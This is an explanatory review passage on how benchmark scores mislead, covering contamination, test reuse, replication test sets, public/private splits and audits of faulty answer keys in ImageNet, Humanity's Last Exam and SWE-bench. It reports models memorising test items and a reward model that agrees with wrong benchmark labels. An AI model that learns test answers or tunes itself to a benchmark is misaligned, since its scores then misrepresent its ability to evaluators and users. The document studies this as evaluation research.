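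The loss on the official solutions was much more sensitive to contamination than the score was. From the uncontaminated models, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that any amount of clean training could reach. A single copy of the test in the training data brought almost all the models below that estimate, but did not noticeably improve accuracy. A full solution is hard to reproduce because the model has to continue correctly at every token. If it has a 99% chance of doing so at each token, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

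Such slips become more likely when the model chooses tokens more randomly. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from always taking the most likely token to sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, compared with about 2 in models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test set. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination.

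The threshold of about 100 copies may not be a safe limit for other models or tests. The whole test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and roughly a fifth of the smallest model's. Far less contamination can raise scores on tests with short answers. In *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in models with up to 8 billion parameters, a single copy of a test item raised accuracy on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and on the multiple-choice tests HellaSwag and PIQA. Accuracy rose little or not at all on questions from the same tests that the researchers had not added to the training data. This level of contamination is realistic, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some released models can write out complete test items.

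Leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that did not leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, with worked answers. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, whether the model trained on exact copies of the questions or reworded versions. Accuracy on the half left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points when only 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded questions, which they estimate to be a natural rate. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, although the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that the model scored close to chance.

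This seems to conflict with the finding that contamination produces only memorisation, but the two studies trained their models differently. Schaeffer and colleagues added raw problems and solutions to the pretraining text of very small models. Spiesberger and colleagues gave a larger model, late in its training, step-by-step answers written by a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5. Those answers may account for part of the gain, since answers from a better teacher model produced larger gains. Whatever the cause, if developers publish half of a benchmark and hide the rest, training on the published half can raise the score on the hidden half without a similar improvement on other tasks.

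### Missing data or an open choice of model

Researchers disagree about whether failures on new data arise because the training data lack something or because the training procedure does not determine which model is chosen. Both are true in the bird example, because the data contain no birds in cities and so nothing in the procedure favours the models that use shape. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) combines the two views by defining an "underspecification gap", the difference between the information in a data set and the information needed to do the task as desired. Developers can close this gap with more varied data or with an assumption built into the model, such as that shape matters more than background.

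Researchers still disagree about whether more data of the same kind would be enough. No amount would be enough if $x_1=x_2$ in every example, but real data are rarely that uniform. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a bird in a city. A model that relies on the background then loses only 0.1 percentage points on a held-out test. With 10,000 test pictures, two models might also disagree on 300 others for unrelated reasons, which gives their difference a margin of about ±0.34 points, so the test is unlikely to show which model is better. A model might still learn the right rule in training, because even a few such pictures favour it. The entity-comparison study is consistent with this. In its small-scale experiments, models learned the correct method only if the training data contained enough examples of the task.

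Teney and colleagues are more sceptical, and argue that larger data sets and models alone cannot supply the missing knowledge. The 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models switched to a correct method, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. The switch is also evidence against blaming the data alone, since the smaller models failed to learn the method from natural text too.

The clearest evidence that the training procedure matters comes from an experiment in which no data was missing. Gaber and colleagues made two copies of English that differed only in the ID number assigned to each token, and trained models on both. Even when the two copies contained the same ordinary text, learning an invented fact in one copy did not help the model answer questions about it in the other. A 7-billion-parameter model did no better, but its two copies did not contain the same documents.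 When the researchers made matching tokens in a 360-million-parameter model share half of their internal representation, an appearance in one copy counted 83% as much as an appearance in the other.

Retraining with new seeds would probably not have revealed this problem, because every run would have had the same weakness. Teney and colleagues note that different starting weights do not always produce very different models, so they add a penalty that forces models to rely on different features. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the data are to blame. To separate the effects of the data from those of the training procedure, researchers have to change the data while keeping the procedure fixed, and then do the reverse.

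## Replications with fresh test questions

Experiments on purpose-built training data show how a test score can mislead, but not whether scores on well-known benchmarks have done so. Researchers can check this by writing a new test using the same procedure as an old one and giving it to the same models. If scores drop, the main difficulty is telling whether the old scores were inflated or the new questions are harder.

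### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, replicated two image tests that researchers had reused for almost ten years. One belongs to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and the other to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The team took new pictures from the same sources as the originals. For ImageNet, they used photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr from about the same years. Two graduate students on the team labelled the new CIFAR-10 pictures, a job that paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, as the original builders had, and gave them nearly the same instructions. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 pictures, and the new ImageNet test had 10,000.

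Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well from the old (both in percent):

$$\begin{aligned}\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{new}&=1.69\times\text{old}-72.7\\ \text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{new}&=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2\end{aligned}$$

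To analyse the drop, write $\hat R_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat R_{\text{new}}$ for a model's error rates on the two tests, and $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ for the rates it would have on unlimited pictures made in the same two ways. Then

$$\hat R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{old}}-\hat R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{reuse of the old test}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{(\hat R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

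Sampling error is at most about 1 point with 10,000 pictures, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop. For a single model, the data can't show how much of the drop comes from reuse of the old test and how much from harder new pictures. Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones, which developers had more time to adapt to the old test. If reuse had inflated the scores, each point gained on the old test should have corresponded to less than one point on the new test. Instead, it corresponded to 1.69 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet.

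The ImageNet pictures provided more direct evidence that difficulty matters. At least ten workers judged whether each candidate picture belonged to its class. The team recorded the share who said it did. They then built three tests from the same candidates and removed wrongly labelled pictures from each by hand.

| How the team chose the pictures | Average share of workers selecting a picture | Average change in accuracy |
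|---|---|---|
| To match the shares for the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from pictures that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected pictures in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Any of the three sets could be taken for a faithful copy of ImageNet, yet average accuracy is 14 percentage points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest. That gap is about as large as the range of accuracies across nearly all the neural networks the team tested.

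In the table, workers selected the original pictures 71% of the time, yet the models scored almost 12 points lower on the new set with the closest selection rate. Noise may partly explain the drop. With about ten judgements per picture, some poor candidates will get a high selection rate by luck, and Flickr searches return many poor candidates. The matched set could therefore contain harder pictures than its recorded rates suggest. Recht and colleagues consider a difference in difficulty the most likely cause of the drop, but could not identify what made the pictures harder. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures where the models did worst as on the originals, so "harder" here means harder for these models.

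### Why the order of the models held

Recht and colleagues sketch a simple theory of how a harder test can lower every score but preserve the ranking. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each model has a skill $s$, and the model is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

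$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A higher $\mu$ lowers every model's accuracy, but more skilful models still score higher. If $\sigma$ is the same in both tests, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by the same amount for every model, so one number per test should be enough to predict all the new scores, and it nearly is. The predictions below use a fall of 0.45 for CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for ImageNet.

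| Model | Old test | New test | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-neural method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.4% |
| ImageNet, pre-neural method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.8% |

The same rise in difficulty lowers the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 3 points and the weakest model's by 12.5, because few pictures are near the limit of the best model's skill. A harder test would therefore produce a slope of roughly 1.69 by itself. This undercuts Recht and colleagues' suggestion that more accurate models are also more robust. It also makes the slope weaker evidence against adaptive reuse, since the slope should be compared with the one a harder test would produce, not with 1. Even so, the best ImageNet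 model's accuracy falls only about a point further than predicted, so any inflation that grew over the years was small. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison would not reveal inflation that affected all the models equally.

Rankings are also stable because models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Only the remaining 15% of pictures affect which model scores higher. With 10,000 new pictures, this overlap reduces the margin of error on the difference between two equally good models from about ±1.2 points to about ±0.8.

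The paper also measures how much this similarity reduces the risk from reusing a test. Under a standard bound, developers can test about 257,000 models chosen in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 original test pictures and still have every score within 1 point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the measured similarity raises that number about fourfold. Similar mistakes and varying difficulty are closely related explanations, because models tend to agree if some pictures are easy for all of them and others are hard for all of them.

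### Kaggle competitions as matched controls

Researchers can measure the effect of reuse more cleanly with a matched control set, a second set of questions from the same source that differs from the first only in that developers got no feedback on it. The private part of a Kaggle test is one example. Kaggle splits each hidden test into public and private parts at random, so neither part should be harder than the other except by chance.

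Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) analysed 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. In 33 of the 34 competitions that ranked entries by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal across all submissions. In the other, the organisers confirmed that the public and private test sets were not a clean random split. Among the top 10% of submissions, two more competitions had substantial gaps between the two scores. One had a public test set of only 90 examples. The other had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller.

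In the four largest accuracy competitions, the typical gap between public and private scores among the top submissions was about 1 point or less, and in one competition the private scores were higher. To check whether gaps this small could be chance, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test data would divide each submission's mistakes at least as unevenly. Large gaps were more common than chance would produce. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which is the pattern adaptive reuse would produce. But many submissions resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence, and with around 200,000 test examples even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Reuse probably inflated some scores very slightly.

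This is much less than the 11 points that a majority-vote attack can gain on 4,000 public answers. The result might not hold everywhere, though, because Kaggle's competitors knew that the private part of the test set would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to optimize for the public score. A company that advertises its score on a public benchmark has less reason to avoid doing so.

### When a good ranking does not carry over

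A new test set built with the original procedure is a mild distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether old and new scores remain closely related under stronger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data from its training source and on data from elsewhere. They then converted the accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, fitted a straight line, and measured how much of the variation it explained.

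The line explained more than 99% of the variation for the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. It explained 98% for models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, with each model scored on the region where it did worst. Models trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures fell on the same line as models trained on all of them. More data of the same kind raised both scores but didn't change the relation between them.

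The relation did not hold for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to detect breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data had accuracies from 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and this apparently lowered some models' accuracy much more than others'. Miller and colleagues still found large differences after averaging each model type's accuracy over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

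The relation also failed when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. For photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, the line explained 88% of the variation among models that had first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those trained from scratch. In such cases, a picture can't be described well by a single level of difficulty, because what is hard for one model may be easy for another. So if the versions of the X-ray classifier rank the same on a fresh test from the original hospital, that is weak evidence about which version will do best at the other four hospitals.

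### Public and private questions for language models

With language models, leakage is usually a bigger worry than adaptive reuse. Some builders of benchmarks now publish part of their questions and keep the rest private as a matched control. For a model $m$, the gap between its public and private scores is

$$g_m=h+e_m+\varepsilon_m$$

where $h$ is how much easier the public questions happen to be for models in general, $e_m$ is what the model gains from exposure to them, and $\varepsilon_m$ covers chance and the model's particular strengths. Only $e_m$ is evidence of a problem. Models that cannot have seen the questions have $e_m=0$, so their average gap estimates $h$, and the spread of their gaps shows how large $\varepsilon_m$ can be.

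*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) provides this kind of baseline. GIM has 820 reasoning problems, 615 of which are now public. The team tested 22 models at various settings, for a total of 47 configurations, and estimated each configuration's ability in logits, a unit based on the logarithm of the odds of success. Ability estimates from the public and private problems correlated at about 0.97. The median gap between the two estimates was 0.13 logits, on a leaderboard that spans about 3 logits, and one configuration in twenty had a gap above 0.45.

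Patel and colleagues kept all 820 problems private until they had tested the models, so no model could have trained on any of them. The result therefore shows how much scores on the two sets differ for models with no exposure, and it is not evidence that publishing questions does no harm. The team plans to review any future model whose gap between the sets exceeds two standard errors. That should be roughly 0.12 logits, given the leaderboard's usual margin of about ±0.05 logits on the full set. About half of the unexposed configurations already exceed that threshold. One based on their actual gaps, such as 0.45, would raise fewer false alarms.

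Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, found larger gaps. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks that require a model to find and combine software tools, such as web search and databases. They split the tasks at random into a public and a private half. Of the 20 models tested, 19 did better on the public half, and the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points.

Part of this could be due to chance in how the tasks were split. For a model that passes 70% of tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 6 points between two random halves of 500 tasks each. Since every model took the same halves, an easier public half would raise almost all the gaps together, but it would not explain why the gaps vary by provider. The average gap was +8.4 points for OpenAI's six models, all of which had gaps of at least 7, compared with +5.2 for Google, +4.8 for Anthropic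 and +3.8 for open-source models.

That pattern could come from exposure to the public tasks. But models from one company also tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so six similar gaps are not six independent pieces of evidence. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence of contamination. To test whether exposure caused the gaps, they would need results from models that finished training before the public tasks came out. If OpenAI's earlier models had the same gap, exposure could not be the cause.

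A small gap doesn't rule out training on the benchmark either, because training on half of a benchmark can raise scores on both halves by about the same amount, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with MuSR. Comparing matched halves can reveal memorised questions, but it is much worse at detecting training that improves performance on one benchmark's type of question and little else.

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

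Changing the questions can expose such narrow training. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that its builders wrote from scratch to limit leakage, according to Epoch AI. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code in 89 of them and updates the reference solutions and automatic checks to match. One change requires lower-case file names. An agent that can do the original task should usually manage the new version, while one that has learned the original solution may reproduce it and fail.

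*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicated the comparison in November 2026 with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The paper takes the drops as a sign that the models may be overfitted to familiar tasks. It also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled hidden rules from another coding benchmark. This makes exposure more plausible but is not evidence about DeepSWE.

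The altered tasks may be harder for any agent, whether or not it is familiar with the originals, because an extra requirement adds another way to fail. If agents met that requirement 82% of the time, regardless of how they did on the rest of the task, DeepSeek's score would fall to 62.2% and Kimi's to 68.7%, close to what the replication found. Agents should meet a rule about file names more often than that, but other changes may not be so easy. The sample is also small. With one attempt at each of 89 tasks, and results on the two versions treated as independent, the margin of error on DeepSeek's drop would be about ±13 points. The replication's margin is probably narrower, since it compared versions of the same tasks and made four attempts at each original and two at each altered one.

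Cognition deliberately made the new tasks in its coding benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and the grading is stricter.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
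| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

The drop in all six scores is not evidence of overfitting. The differences between the drops are more interesting, because the models started with such similar scores that a uniform rise in difficulty should have lowered them all by about the same amount. Instead, SWE-2 fell from third place to last, while the other five kept their order. SWE-2 may lack abilities that larger tasks need, or its score on the old version may have been inflated. Without a control, the scores fit either explanation.

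The simplest control for altered tasks is a model that finished training before the originals were published. If it also scored 13 points lower on MaxxBench than on DeepSWE, the altered tasks would be harder. Builders of a new benchmark could create a better control by writing two versions of every task in advance, then randomly choosing one to publish and one to withhold. The withheld versions would be no harder on average, so a drop too large to be chance would have to come from exposure to the published ones.

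## Audits of test sets for wrong answers and leaked questions

Finding the faulty questions in a test requires checking, item by item, whether the answer key is correct and whether the question has appeared in models' training data. A drop in scores on a fresh test does not show which of the old questions were at fault. Audits since 2021 have found faults in between 0.15% and 42% of a test's items.

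### How flawed items change a score

Call an item flawed if its answer key rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. If a share $\rho$ of the items is flawed, and a model passes a share $a$ of the sound items and a share $b$ of the flawed ones, then

$$\text{observed score}=(1-\rho)\,a+\rho\,b$$

Suppose 30% of the items are flawed, and a model passes 95% of the sound items and 20% of the flawed ones. Its score is $0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.2=0.725$, so it seems to fail more than a quarter of the test, although it fails only 5% of the sound items.

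For two models, the difference in scores is

$$(1-\rho)(a_1-a_2)+\rho\,(b_1-b_2)$$

If both models pass flawed items at the same rate, the last term is zero. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks. With $\rho=0.3$, a 5-point lead on the sound items becomes 3.5 points overall. In that case, the order reverses only if the weaker model does better on the flawed items by more than about 12 points. A model could gain such an advantage by learning the annotators' habits or by having seen the answers.

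### Labels on photographs

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the source of the 3.3% average given earlier, describes an audit of ten well-known test sets. The researchers used a trained model to flag items where another label seemed more likely than the recorded one. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, which was the case for about half of the flagged labels. Estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The rate for ImageNet was nearly 6%.

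This method misses errors that the model does not flag. When experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found errors in 16% of the labels. Since 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, this adds about 14 percentage points to the estimated error rate, and the researchers concluded that the true rate was closer to 20%.

That figure depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the unflagged faulty cases, the picture showed two things and the recorded label was only one of the correct answers. If we leave such pictures out, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports similar uncertainty in two other relabelings of the same 50,000 pictures, from 2020 and 2026. The error rate is 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other, and they agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the pictures.

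In the 2021 paper, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. The ranking changed only when the researchers scored the models on the mislabeled pictures alone. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these pictures by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger networks are better at reproducing the annotators' systematic mistakes, which would give them a higher $b$. They calculate that if the share of mislabeled pictures in the test rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

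Part of this reversal is probably an artifact of the method. The researchers used ResNet-50's predictions to flag ImageNet pictures, and this subset contains only pictures for which the workers preferred the label suggested by ResNet-50's predictions. Networks that make similar predictions therefore had an advantage on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

### Tests built from what models get wrong

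When models do too well on a benchmark, builders often make a harder one by keeping only the items that current models fail. But models also fail items that have wrong labels. Guo measured this effect with 66 ImageNet classifiers, which all got the same 1,892 pictures wrong. Of the pictures with a clear verdict on the label, 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of ImageNet as a whole.

The share of wrong labels in the new test is $\pi c/f$, where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the original collection, $f$ is the share of all items the builder keeps, and $c$ is the share of wrongly labeled items the builder keeps. Here $\pi$ is 11.1%, $f$ is 3.8%, and $c$ works out to about 21%. All 66 classifiers failed on only about 1.7% of the correctly labeled pictures, so a wrongly labeled picture was about 12 times as likely to end up in the harder test as a correctly labeled one. Only 11%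 of the pictures that every classifier failed on were what a builder would want, namely correctly labeled pictures of a single object in which no classifier recognized anything that was there.

ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark of pictures that a model called CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed-in versions. About half of the pictures come from ImageNet, and Guo found that for 32% of those he could check, none of the accepted answers was correct.

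Guo then rescored the ImageNet half in two ways. The lenient method accepts both the correct labels and the original ones, and raises the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. The strict method accepts only what the picture shows and leaves out pictures with no ImageNet object. It raises the same model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model no longer gets credit for the 13% of its earlier successes that matched a wrong label. Most of the gain under lenient scoring therefore comes from correcting the answer key only where this helps the model. Under strict scoring, models in the top ten move by at most two places.

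Builders can avoid the problem by checking the pictures they keep. ImageNet-A also contains pictures that a classifier got wrong, but its builders then had people select clear pictures of single objects. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, found wrong labels in 10% of a sample, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. The sample was small, and the annotator could not decide on 60 of its 200 pictures.

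### Questions written by experts

Expert-written questions are harder to audit because few people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review each question and compared the recorded answers with repeated attempts by several language models. When a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and other experts made the final decision.

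The team approved 641 questions as they stood, revised 1,170 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores. The team changed the question or the answer in 624 cases, a quarter of the exam. About 90% of the faults in the answers were plain mistakes. One question asked at what rate a language model should accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The recorded answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences, but in the method's theory the rate is exactly 1.

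The team tested seven models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections:

| Model | Corrected items, before | Corrected items, after | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
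| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.2% | 48.5% | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Every score rose, but the ranking stayed the same except that one tie was broken. The stronger models mostly passed more of the flawed items, so $b$ reinforced the ranking that $a$ produced.

The corrected questions seem suspiciously easy for the weaker models. By the flawed-item formula, Grok 4.1 passed about 24% of the unchanged questions and 43% of the corrected ones. One possible reason is that the unchanged questions include the 689 unsettled ones, some of which probably have wrong answers too. Another is that the team used models' answers to help find errors. An error is easiest to notice when several models agree on a different answer, and those questions are easy for models. Errors in questions that no model can answer are more likely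 to remain.

Keeping a test hidden does not protect it from such errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all private, that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, after a human review. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

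If each of those errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, since a badly worded problem can still have a correct recorded answer. All scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Outsiders could not have found most of these errors because they could not see the problems, so the builders of a hidden test have to arrange such audits themselves.

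### Using models to find errors

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items that stronger models are less likely to get "right". They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from research on human exams, describes the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key on an item as

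$$P(\theta)=g+(u-g)\,\sigma\big(k(\theta-t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $t$ is the item's difficulty, $k$ is the steepness of the curve, $g$ is the success rate of very weak models, and $u$ is the success rate of very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $u=1$ and once with $u=0$. If $u=0$ fits better, stronger models tend to give a different answer from the recorded one, and the item is suspect.

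GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 items with the strongest evidence of this kind as mislabeled, taking into account the judgments of several other strong models. This figure is less reliable than it sounds, because if all of these models share a misconception, the method will count a correct label as an error and GPT-5.4 will probably confirm the error.

Many of the errors came from automatic rules for building tests. In one item, one such rule favored an answer saying women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Other errors came from older data sets that builders had reused without checking. Some items had no single best answer.

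Wrong labels can also reveal that a model has learned a test's answer key. Land and Bikel tested six reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. On tests of preferences between answers, one of the six, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Good judgment cannot explain this, since a good judge should reject the answers wrongly labeled as better. The model may have trained on the same labels, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks, but its answers alone are not enough to determine which.

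Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 the more general task of inspecting each test item's instructions, software environment and grading. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at about $0.60 per task. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and partly confirmed another 18%, so the true share of tasks with major problems may be closer to a fifth. Such audits are cheap enough for any benchmark, but people still need to check the results.

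### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a faulty answer key is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. The answer key is a set of automatic tests that the model cannot see. The project's programmers wrote many of those tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work equally well.

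OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025) that only 5–10% of these were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, 6% of the benchmark would be faulty, or 10% if it also held for tasks that only one or two of the systems solved.

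Eight months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a larger audit. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI had picked tasks that were likely to be faulty, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

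In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required specific details of the original fix. One task was to make a program read type hints, and its tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things outside the task description. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other faults that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

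Epoch AI's estimate was too low, partly because Brand and Denain examined fewer tasks and found flaws in a smaller share of them. Both audits also focused on tasks that models failed, so they were unlikely to find tests that accept bad fixes. Yu and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, looked for such tests and found them in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading model would have solved about 97% of the other tasks. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had been added to the software at around that version. The 31 tasks are worth up to 6.2 percentage points,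 slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best score over the previous six months.

OpenAI then looked for signs of memorization in models from three companies. It used GPT-5 to prompt each model about each task over 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out details. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced code from the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the bug report and the exact code change. This shows that leakage occurred, but OpenAI published only selected examples, not the share of tasks each model could reproduce, so the effect on scores is unclear. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

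Wang and colleagues estimated how much the flaws matter by removing every SWE-bench Verified task in which their agent had found a problem, even a minor one. The top score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. The top three systems kept their rank, but some others moved by up to eight places. The systems in fourth to fifteenth place were within 0.8 points of each other on the remaining tasks, so their order could easily be due to chance.

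### How models pass broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five software engineers examined each task. The two reviews gave different totals, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

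The best reported score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, more than the number of sound tasks by either count:

| | Agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Highest score without passing any broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks passed by a model that scored 80.3% | 56 | 105 |

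Even if the leading model solved every sound task, it must have passed between 28% and 42% of the broken ones. If it solved 95% of the sound tasks and 30% of the benchmark was broken, it passed 46% of the broken tasks.

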